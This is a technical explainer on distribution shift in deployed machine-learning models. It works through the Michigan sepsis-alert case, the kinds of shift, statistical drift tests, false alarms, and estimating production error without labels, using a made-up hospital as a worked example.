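# Distribution shift in deployed models: finding out what a model is responding to when its inputs change

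## What distribution shift is and why deployed models fail silently

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or last check a statistical model and the data it receives in use. A machine-learning model applies patterns from past cases to new ones, so its accuracy depends on how closely the new cases resemble the old. When the resemblance weakens, accuracy often falls, but nothing in the software indicates the drop, and the model keeps returning predictions in the usual format.

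The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan Hospital is a well-documented case of distribution shift. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, to warn staff which inpatients might be developing it. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model was raising spurious alerts because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and, with them, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI governing committee, chaired by a co-author of the paper, made the decision to switch it off.

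It is harder to say how far the model itself had failed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic model's alerts before and during the pandemic. The share of inpatients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Alerts per day rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, and some of the extra ones may well have been, because hospitals had cancelled elective operations and so had sicker patients on average. The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. According to Digital Health Insights, in *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019 found that it missed two-thirds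 of sepsis cases and frequently gave false alarms.

At Michigan, nurses gave the warning by complaining of too many alerts, but a slower shift might not prompt any complaints. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 of the later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance, a difference few doctors would notice on a ward.

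### Terms

A model, for present purposes, is a function f that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. The entries in the description are features (age, temperature, white-cell count), and together they make up the input X. The label Y is the correct answer, here whether the patient had sepsis. A loss ℓ scores each prediction against the label; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over the whole distribution of cases,

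R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

goes by the name of risk. With the 0–1 loss it is just the error rate.

Reference data are labelled cases, either from training (preferably held out from the fitting) or from an earlier period when the model performed acceptably. Production data are the cases that the deployed model receives. Anyone with the reference data can compute R on them, but computing R on production data is usually impossible when it matters, because the formula needs Y, which arrives late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank, which may confirm a fraud only when a customer reports it or a chargeback comes in, and which learns of a loan default months after lending the money. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) adds that labels in medicine are expensive,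 and that there may be none for checking a model that predicts events far ahead. Deployed models fail silently mainly because their error rate can rise while the labels needed to measure it are missing.

### Kinds of shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting up the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), differs between production and the reference data. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it this way under the name dataset shift. P(X, Y) can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X), where P(X) describes which inputs occur and P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is for a given input. It can also be factored as P(Y)P(X|Y), where P(Y) describes how common each label is and P(X|Y) describes which inputs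 are typical of it. Naming a kind of shift means claiming which of these factors has changed and which has stayed the same.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The pictures look different, but what makes something a cat has not changed.

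*Label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu in winter than in summer, but flu produces the same symptoms in both seasons.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States; a translation system could be right in one region and wrong in another. A medical example is the blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. Finlayson and colleagues note in the *Supplement* to their letter that older versions of the test were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive versions can be positive in a variety of conditions. A "positive" entry in a patient's record therefore no longer means what it did under the older test.

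These definitions overlap, because a change in P(Y) can also change P(Y|X). Suppose that 90% of people with flu have a fever and 5% of people without flu do. If 1% of patients have flu, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. If 10% have flu, the probability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. Only P(Y) differs between the two cases. It is simplest to reserve the term concept shift for changes in P(Y|X) that a change in P(Y) alone cannot explain.

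Covariate shift and label shift can overlap too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that a single change can meet both definitions, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) holds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot tell the two apart. Somebody has to bring in knowledge of how the data arise. Moreno-Torres and colleagues do this by asking what causes what. A disease causes its symptoms, so in diagnosis label shift is the natural suspicion; in card fraud, on their account, the user's behaviour determines the label, and covariate shift is the natural one. (Readers who go to the older literature should check definitions as they go. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual sense, and their own definition of concept shift requires P(X) to stay fixed,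 which the one above does not.)

Finlayson and colleagues' account of Michigan contains more than one kind of shift. The patients were different people, so P(X) changed. Many of them now had a fever from a virus and no bacterial sepsis, so the probability of sepsis given a fever fell, which is concept shift. That classification depends on what the record contains. If X had included a COVID-19 test result, the probability of sepsis given both fever and test result might have been fairly stable, and the same events would have counted as covariate shift.

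Concept shift can also occur without any change in the inputs. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a world in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same. Because P(X) is unchanged, no method could detect the swap without labels, even though a model that used to be nearly always right would now be nearly always wrong. Real cases are milder, but inputs alone still carry no information about a change confined to P(Y|X).

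### A hospital with two age groups

A made-up hospital makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its diagnostic model errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. At first 80% of the patients are younger and 20% older. Overall error is the error in each group, weighted by the group's share:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 4% + 4% = 8%.

Then a nearby retirement community opens and the mix moves to half and half:

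0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 2.5% + 10% = 12.5%.

The error rate has risen by more than half, although neither the model nor the way the disease appears in each patient has changed. This is a simple case of covariate shift, because the mix of ages changed while the relation between patient and diagnosis stayed the same. An auditor who checked the two groups separately would still find error rates of 5% and 20%, and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

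The rise to 12.5% could come from a change in the patients' ages, a new strain of the disease, or a pipeline fault. A pipeline fault is an error in collecting or transforming the data that alters the recorded inputs while the patients stay the same.

### Shortcuts and brittleness

Two models can have the same error rate on the reference data but use different rules, and the difference may show only when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort them correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A test set from the same source contains the same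 coincidences, so a high score on it cannot show which rule the network learned. The network had learned to use position, and when the positions changed, it did no better than guessing.

Position in those pictures is a *shortcut*, a feature that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the reference data but not elsewhere. A feature does no damage if the model ignores it, or if it still predicts the label wherever the model is used. Shortcuts also occur in medical imaging. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

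A model is *brittle* if it is accurate on the reference data but goes wrong after a change that a competent person would ignore. A radiologist who moves to another hospital can still read chest X-rays even if the metal token on them has a different shape. This definition unavoidably depends on a judgement about the task, because someone has to decide which rule is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues say this is "in the eye of the beholder". For most tasks, though, people agree readily enough.

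A rise in errors therefore doesn't prove that a model is brittle. The model at the made-up hospital does no worse on any patient than it did before. After the change at Michigan, doctors also had to reconsider what a fever meant.

### Four questions

When a deployed model may be in trouble, there are four things to find out, and they come in a natural order:

1. Have the inputs changed?
2. Does the change hurt the model's performance?
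3. If performance has fallen, which change accounts for the loss?
4. What in the input does the model rely on?

A chart of patients' ages would show that the inputs in the hospital example have changed, but not whether the change does harm. If the mix had instead moved from 80/20 to 95/5, the overall error would have dropped to 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes that many shifts have no effect on a given model and that some improve its performance. The effect of a shift also depends on the model. One with an 8% error rate in both age groups would have kept that rate after the move to 50/50.

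Knowing that the inputs shifted and performance fell does not show that the shift caused the fall. Suppose that as the hospital's patients grew older, more of them also began to arrive by ambulance, but that within each age group the model's error rate is the same however patients arrive. A comparison of the inputs would show both changes, but the change in age mix accounts for the entire 4.5-point increase in error.

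Even when a change in patients' ages explains the whole loss of accuracy, the model may not rely on age. It may receive each patient's age but barely use it, relying instead on blood values that separate sick from healthy patients less clearly in older people. Changing only the recorded age would then leave almost every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues recognize that a variable the model never uses can alter its performance by affecting the variables it does use. A model can also depend heavily on a hospital's metal token for years without losing accuracy, as long as the X-rays keep coming from the same hospitals.

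If the hospital's engineers assumed the age field was causing the errors and deleted it, the hospital would still have the same older patients with the same blood values, and the error rate would stay at about 12.5%.

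## Detecting that the inputs have changed

Two groups of patients always differ a little, even when they come from the same population, so a hospital comparing this month's admissions with last year's needs a way to tell change from chance. A two-sample test does this. It takes a sample of reference data and a sample of production data and starts from the null hypothesis that both have the same distribution:

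H₀: P_ref(X) = P_prod(X).

The analyst computes a statistic, a single number that grows as the samples diverge, and works out how large it would tend to be if H₀ were true. A formula gives the answer for some statistics. Otherwise, the analyst runs a permutation test, which means pooling the two samples, splitting them at random into groups of the original sizes, recomputing the statistic, and repeating this many times. The p-value is the probability, under H₀, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. If it falls below a significance level α chosen beforehand, usually 0.05, the analyst rejects H₀ and declares a shift. Even when nothing has changed, a test at the 0.05 level raises a false alarm about one time in twenty. The test uses only inputs, so it can run before any labels arrive.

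### One feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature across the two samples. Let F(z) be the share of cases with a value of z or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_prod(z)|.

Suppose the made-up hospital divides younger from older patients at age 65. The younger group makes up 80% of patients in the reference data and 50% in production, so the curves are 0.3 apart at that age. If the gap is no wider at any other age, D = 0.3.

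Whether a gap of 0.3 is statistically significant depends on the number of patients. With n reference cases and m production cases, the test rejects H₀ at the 0.05 level when D exceeds roughly 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). With 30 patients in each sample, the threshold is 0.35, so a gap of 0.3 would not be significant. With 200 in each, the threshold falls to 0.14, and the same gap would be significant.

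For a feature with categories instead of numbers, such as the ward, the usual choice is the chi-squared test. It compares the count O in each category of each sample with the count E that equal proportions would produce:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

The hospital's reference sample has 80 younger and 20 older patients, and its production sample has 50 of each. If the proportions were equal, both samples would have 65 younger and 35 older patients. The differences from these expected counts give X² = 19.8, which is above the critical value of 3.84.

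Banks and other lenders more often use the population stability index (PSI), which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes as the most widely used measure of its kind. The analyst divides a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each. If r_j is the share of reference cases in bin j and s_j the share of production cases,

PSI = Σ (s_j − r_j) ln(s_j / r_j).

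Every term is zero or positive, since the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The sum equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, added up in both directions. For the hospital's move from 80/20 to 50/50,

PSI = (0.5 − 0.8) ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.42 (from unrounded terms).

Under a widely used rule of thumb from Lewis, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. A value of 0.42 would therefore set off an alarm. The value would still be 0.42 if the model erred equally often on younger and older patients, because the formula doesn't use error rates.

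The cut-offs are conventions, and they vary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a significant change at 0.2. If the hospital's patient mix had shifted from 80/20 to 95/5, the change that lowered the model's error rate, PSI would be 0.23, which is significant by Metric Hub's threshold but small by Lewis's rule.

Fixed cut-offs also don't account for sample size. When the population has not changed, PSI over k bins averages about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, that average is 0.18. *A critical review* cites work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution and argued for critical values from that distribution instead of the rule of thumb. PSI is also infinite when a category occurs in only one of the samples,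 because the logarithm in its formula is then infinite. Wider bins avoid this, but they hide any movement inside a bin.

### All features at once

Suppose temperature and pulse each keep the same distribution, but patients with a high temperature no longer tend to have a fast pulse, perhaps because somebody joined the wrong rows of two tables. Separate tests on temperature and pulse would not detect this, because only the relationship between the two has changed.

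Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It needs a kernel κ, a function that scores the similarity of two cases, near 1 for almost identical ones and near 0 for distant ones. A common choice is κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), where σ is the median distance between cases. With reference cases x and production cases x′, the estimate is

MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} κ(x_i, x_j) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} κ(x′_i, x′_j) − 2/(nm) Σ_{i,j} κ(x_i, x′_j).

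In words, this is the average similarity within the reference data, plus the average similarity within production, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both samples come from one distribution, a case resembles members of the other sample as much as members of its own, and the terms cancel on average. A permutation test gives the p-value. The method takes a lot of computation on large samples, since comparing 10,000 cases with another 10,000 involves about 200 million pairs. Its power to detect a shift also falls as the number of features grows.

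A domain classifier turns the problem into one of prediction. The analyst labels every reference case 0 and every production case 1, trains a classifier on half the cases to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two distributions are the same and the samples equally large, no classifier can beat a coin toss in the long run, so a binomial test of

H₀: accuracy = 0.5

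doubles as a test for shift. In the hospital example, the best rule that uses only age group is to guess "production" for every older patient and "reference" for every younger one. It is right for 80% of reference cases and 50% of production cases, or 65% overall. On 100 held-out patients, 65 correct guesses would come up by luck about twice in a thousand tries. In general the best achievable accuracy is ½ + ½ TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of cases (0.3 here).

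Unlike the KS test or MMD, a domain classifier also ranks individual cases. An analyst can take the patients it most confidently assigns to the production data and look at what they have in common.

### How the detectors compared

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known early comparison of these methods. The researchers used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). They added noise to the test images, rotated and enlarged them, removed images of one class, and made adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to fool a classifier. These changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. The researchers then gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 test images and recorded how often it flagged a shift at the 0.05 level.

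An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so most of the detectors compressed it first. One kind of compression needed no new model. The researchers ran the images through a classifier trained on the original task and compared the probabilities it gave to each of the ten classes, with one KS test per class. Their results, averaged over all the simulated shifts, include these detection rates:

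| Detector | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD after compression by an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The class probabilities did best overall, and a deployed classifier usually produces them anyway. They can miss a shift, since very different inputs may receive the same probabilities, but Rabanser and colleagues thought this unlikely unless someone was trying to evade detection. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, and it trains on only half of them.

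The size of the shift affected detection more than the choice of detector did. A detector using class probabilities detected large shifts 54% of the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts as often. The tests also found an unplanned shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, which were supposedly split at random. The digit 6 leaned slightly further to the right in the training set, but the shift did not harm the classifier.

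The experiment is old now, and it covered only image classification with artificial shifts and independently drawn samples. Production data arrive in order, and one day's data tend to resemble the next day's. Rabanser and colleagues left that case to future work.

There is less evidence about how well monitoring works in live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported an offline or controlled evaluation, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live production. Most of the claims without an evaluation came from tool makers' websites.

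### Which features moved

Testing every feature separately to locate a shift usually flags too many features, because a change in one variable alters the distribution of everything it influences.

Suppose a blood marker is raised in 10% of the hospital's younger patients and 60% of its older ones. With the original 80/20 mix of younger and older patients, 20% of all patients have a raised marker. After the mix shifts to 50/50, 35% do. Testing each input separately would flag age and the marker, along with blood pressure, kidney function and number of prescriptions if those also vary with age. But only the mix of ages has changed, and within each age group the marker is raised as often as before.

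Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, proposed testing each feature given all the others. Writing x_−j for every feature except feature j, the null hypothesis for feature j is

P_prod(x_j | x_−j) = P_ref(x_j | x_−j) for every value of x_−j.

In the example, this test would flag age but not the marker. The marker is still raised in 10% of younger patients and 60% of older ones, but older people now make up 86% of patients with a raised marker, up from 60%.

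One motive for using conditional tests is security. An intruder who takes over one sensor in a network can replay yesterday's readings, and the sensor's distribution will look normal. A conditional test can still detect the mismatch between the replayed readings and what neighbouring sensors are recording now.

Estimating a separate conditional distribution for every feature is slow, but there is a shortcut. The logarithm of the joint density splits into two parts:

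log P(x) = log P(x_j | x_−j) + log P(x_−j).

The last term does not involve x_j, so the slope of log P(x) in the direction of x_j equals the slope of the conditional log density. One gradient calculation therefore gives the slopes for all features. Kulinski and colleagues fitted a density model to each sample and, for each feature, averaged the squared difference between the two models' slopes. A test took 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for a version that used KS statistics to compare the conditional distributions.

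They tried the conditional test on 25 simulated sensors, one of which might be replaying readings. When the other sensors carried a fair amount of information about the compromised one, the test found the right sensor in 96% of attacks, and 93% of its alarms were correct. KS tests on single sensors inevitably found none, because the simulated attack left each sensor's own distribution unchanged. A more informative result is that the conditional test weakened quickly as the sensors became less related, finding 13% of attacks at the lowest level of dependence.

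The method assumes that no sensor's value causes another's, which isn't true of hospital data. Suppose the patients are still 80% younger and 20% older, but the laboratory recalibrates its equipment, so that the marker now reads as raised in 20% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. The share of older people among patients with a raised marker falls from 60% to 47%. A conditional test would correctly flag the marker, but it would also flag age, although the patients' ages have not changed. Conditional tests can therefore flag the causes of the variable that changed, whereas separate tests tend to flag its effects.

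The analyst can get round this by supplying the causal structure. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe a method by Budhathoki and colleagues that uses it. The method breaks the joint distribution into causal mechanisms, each of which is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. It then replaces mechanisms in the reference distribution with those from production and measures how far each replacement shifts the distribution. In the recalibration example, only the mechanism for the marker would differ. The analyst has to know the causal graph in advance, however.

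The importance a domain classifier gives to each feature can also help identify which features have changed. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) describes a method that repeatedly trains a classifier to separate the samples, estimates from its predictions how far apart they are, and uses its importance scores to identify the features responsible. In the example where only the ages changed, a well-fitted classifier would rely on age and ignore the marker, because the marker adds no information once age is known. If the hospital's data did not record age, the importance scores would identify the marker instead.

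### Describing how the data moved

An analyst can know that age and income have shifted without knowing how. The usual next step is to compare averages, which can mislead. Kulinski and Inouye suggest describing a shift with a transport map, a rule T that moves each reference case to a new position so that the moved cases, taken together, look like production data. Comparing averages amounts to using the map T(x) = x + (μ_prod − μ_ref), which moves every case by the same amount.

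Many maps would turn one distribution into another. Kulinski and Inouye start from the optimal transport map, the one that moves cases the least in total, and look for a simpler map that comes close to it. A k-sparse map may change only k features. A k-cluster map divides the cases into k groups and moves each group by its own fixed amount. To measure how much of the shift a map accounts for, they define

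PercentExplained = 1 − W²(moved reference, production) / W²(reference, production),

where W² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that cases must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

In the hospital example, comparing averages misses most of the shift. If we code younger patients as 0 and older ones as 1, changing the mix from 80/20 to 50/50 means moving 30% of patients from 0 to 1, so W² = 0.3. A map based only on the averages would instead move every patient up by 0.3, as if each had become 0.3 of an age group older. W² is still 0.21 after that move, so the map explains only 30% of the shift.

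Kulinski and Inouye tried k-cluster maps on data from the 1994 United States census, treating men as the reference sample and women as the shifted one. On average, women were 20 percentage points less likely to earn over $50,000. A map with four clusters showed the largest gap among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share of high earners fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women. A list of changed pixels would be useless for images, so they trained a network to redraw tissue slides from one hospital in the style of another. The pairs of pictures made differences in staining easy to see.

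Kulinski and Inouye warn that a transport map describes a shift and should not be read as a causal account of it. In the census example, the map changes people from male to female and lowers their income, but no one in the data went through that change. The result also depends on the units, because the optimal map minimises distance and a feature recorded in larger numbers contributes more to that distance. A k-cluster map will produce k groups even if the data contain no natural ones.

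### False alarms

With enough data, the KS test will nearly always reject H₀, even when the difference is small. Its critical distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and no two months of real data have exactly the same distribution.

In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022), Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues describe monitoring three sales forecasting models for retailers at IBM. Each model covered hundreds of thousands or millions of product-location combinations. For periods of roughly one to three weeks in March 2022, they compared the models' features and predictions with the training data, and checked each forecast against actual sales a week later. They hoped that a statistical test for shift would give early warning of worse forecasts.

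Every Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test that Eck and colleagues reported was highly significant, yet forecast accuracy stayed steady throughout. With 332,000 cases per sample, the size of the smallest data set, a gap of 0.0033 between the two cumulative distribution curves is significant at the 0.05 level. On one day the gap in predicted sales was 0.065, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, but a plot of the two curves showed no change that would matter to the business. Eck and colleagues concluded that none of the tests was operationally meaningful. Because the forecasts never got worse, the study could not show whether the tests would have given warning of a decline.

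An obvious remedy is to base the alarm on the size of the difference and use the p-value only to check that the difference is real. Eck and colleagues reported the Bhattacharyya coefficient for this purpose, which measures the overlap of two distributions from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a complete match). A measure of size still needs a cut-off, however, and they left choosing one to future work. For the hospital's move to 50/50, the coefficient is √(0.8 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.95, which is close to a complete match, yet the PSI for the same move is far above its alarm level.

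Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of d tests at level α raises an alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^d. At α = 0.05, that is 64% for 20 features and over 99% for 100. The Bonferroni correction runs each test at level α/d, which keeps the overall chance at or below α however the features are related, but makes each test less sensitive. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is about 0.00006 or lower, which requires a gap between the KS curves about 1.7 times as wide as for a single test.

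Testing repeatedly over time produces more false alarms, just as testing more features does. A monitor that tests fresh data every day at the 0.05 level will raise about 18 false alarms a year. The simplest fix is to divide a total false-alarm probability α across the days, for instance by running the test on day t at level α/(t(t + 1)). These levels add up to α over an unlimited number of days, but they soon become so strict that the test would detect only a very large shift.

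Sequential tests use the data better. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a domain classifier receives a fresh reference case or a fresh production case, and the classifier guesses which it is. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets 30% of the current total, at even odds, that each guess is correct. If nothing has shifted, every bet is fair, and Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, limits the chance of the total *ever* reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every case, for as long as the monitor runs, and declare a shift when the total reaches 20, with an overall false-alarm rate of at most 5%. In the hospital example, where the classifier is right 65% of the time, that would take about 65 cases.

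The drawback is that the total shrinks while the inputs stay the same. After 1,000 cases without a shift, it would typically be so small that detecting a new shift would take about 1,000 more. Monitors meant to run for years therefore reset the total from time to time, and their designers settle for a known average interval between false alarms.

None of these corrections helps when the data are constantly changing for harmless reasons. Kulinski and colleagues tested their sensor method on household energy use, gas-sensor readings and daily COVID-19 deaths. With the data in their original order, it reported an attack every time, whether or not there was one. They then recalibrated the threshold on stretches of clean data so that ordinary change over time would not count as a shift. That removed most of the alarms, but also most of the detections. The method now found 9% of the attacks in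 the energy data, 2% in the gas data and none in the COVID-19 data. When they shuffled the same data to remove the time order, it found at least 83% in each dataset. A threshold low enough to catch the attacks in the original data would have set off constant alarms. Engineers who receive too many alerts stop paying attention to them, which Naveed and colleagues list among the common problems of monitoring in practice.

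## Telling a harmful shift from a harmless one

A shift is harmful if it lowers the performance of a particular model on a particular measure. In the notation used so far, the harm is the change in average loss,

Δ = R_prod(f) − R_ref(f).

Deciding whether a shift is harmful requires choosing the model f, the loss used in R, and a tolerance ε, the largest increase in R that the model's users can accept. The shift counts as harmful when Δ exceeds ε. Two-sample tests and the PSI use none of these choices, so a large value from either is not enough to determine whether the shift is harmful.

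Whether a shift counts as harmful can depend on how harm is measured. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained models on four tabular datasets with certain groups mostly or wholly left out, then brought those groups back, creating 7,273 artificial shifts. Using the true errors and no tolerance for added error, one test detected a rise in the average error in 17% of the shifts, while another detected a rise in the share of cases with large errors in 41%.

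Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, produced a sharper split between two performance measures with two chest X-ray classifiers. For each disease, they moved every patient's score by the same amount. The ranking of patients stayed the same, and so did the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, got slightly worse. This shift would harm a hospital that reads the scores as probabilities, but not one that uses them only to decide which X-ray to read first.

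Measuring Δ directly requires production labels, which often arrive late. Leest and colleagues give fraud, loan default and churn as examples. In the case of churn, a company learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity. Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant will not find out whether that person would have repaid. Engineers watch drift metrics instead, although Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between those metrics and actual performance loss as weak.

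### Reweighting the reference data

Importance weighting estimates production error from labelled reference cases by giving more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = P_prod(x) / P_ref(x),

and the estimate is the weighted average loss on the reference data. It works because

R_prod(f) = Σ P_prod(x) · loss(x) = Σ P_ref(x) · w(x) · loss(x),

where loss(x) is the model's average loss on inputs equal to x. The formula uses the same loss(x) for both periods, which is justified if P(Y|X) has stayed the same. Importance weighting in this form therefore assumes covariate shift.

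In the made-up hospital, the mix of younger and older patients moved from 80/20 to 50/50. Each younger patient in the reference data gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Out of 100 reference patients, the model erred on 4 of the 80 younger ones and 4 of the 20 older ones, so the estimate is

(4 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5) / 100 = 12.5%,

which is the true production error. Nobody had to label a single new patient.

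With many features, the analyst can take the weights from a domain classifier. If the two samples are the same size, a case's weight is the odds that it came from production. In the hospital's pooled sample, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 71% of older patients come from production, so the odds are 2.5 to 1.

Every kind of case that occurs in production must also occur in the reference data, because weighting can't make up for a group with no members. Groups that are much rarer in the reference data than in production need large weights, which make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this precision is (Σw)²/Σw², the approximate number of unweighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. For the 100 hospital patients, it is 64. If only 1% of the reference patients had been older, each older patient would have a weight of 50, and 1,000 reference patients would give an estimate about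 as precise as one from 40 unweighted patients.

Under label shift, the weights w(y) = P_prod(y)/P_ref(y) depend on the label instead. If the inputs typical of each label have not changed, the analyst can estimate P_prod(y) without production labels from how often the model makes each prediction.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

Suppose that the hospital's patient mix moves to 50/50 and, at the same time, a new strain of the disease raises the model's error among older patients from 20% to 30%. The true error is now

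0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

The importance-weighted estimate is still 12.5%, because the weights use only the patients' ages and the errors come from the reference data. If the strain doesn't change the recorded inputs, a hospital with the strain and one without it have the same reference data and the same unlabelled production data. Any method that uses only those data must therefore give both hospitals the same estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Without any assumption about how the labels behave, the true error could be anything from 0 to 100%.

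Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the labelled reference distribution, the unlabelled production inputs and the analyst's assumptions together determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in production only if they also determine P(Y|X) there. Estimating a model's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data.

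They also showed that a method that is right under covariate shift gives the wrong answer under label shift, and vice versa. The difference is easy to compute in the flu example. As before, 90% of people with flu have a fever, and so do 5% of people without it. A crude model diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever. In the reference data, 1% of patients have flu, 5.85% have a fever, and the model misdiagnoses 5.05%. In production, 13.5% have a fever, and there are no labels.

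If this is label shift, the share π of patients with flu satisfies 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.135, so π = 10%. The model misses a tenth of the flu cases and wrongly diagnoses 5% of the other patients, so its error is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.5%. If it is covariate shift, a patient with a fever still has flu only 15% of the time. The model is then wrong about 85% of the patients with a fever, who are now a much larger group, and its error is 11.5%. The shift is nearly harmless if it is label shift, but it more than doubles the error if it is covariate shift. We can't tell which it is without knowing why more patients have a fever.

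### Confidence and disagreement

Many classifiers attach a probability to each prediction. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, the model's average confidence on production data estimates its accuracy there. But a model calibrated on reference data often loses its calibration after a shift. Garg and colleagues applied this method to natural shifts in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, and by 6 after they recalibrated the model on reference data.

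Their own method, average thresholded confidence, makes a weaker assumption about the probabilities. The analyst chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of reference predictions below it equals the model's error rate on the reference data. The estimated production error rate is the share of production predictions below the same threshold. Suppose the hospital's model errs on 8% of reference patients, and 8% of its reference predictions have a confidence below 0.7. If 12% of production predictions fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 12%. The predictions below the threshold don't have to be the wrong ones, but their number must still equal the number of errors after the shift.

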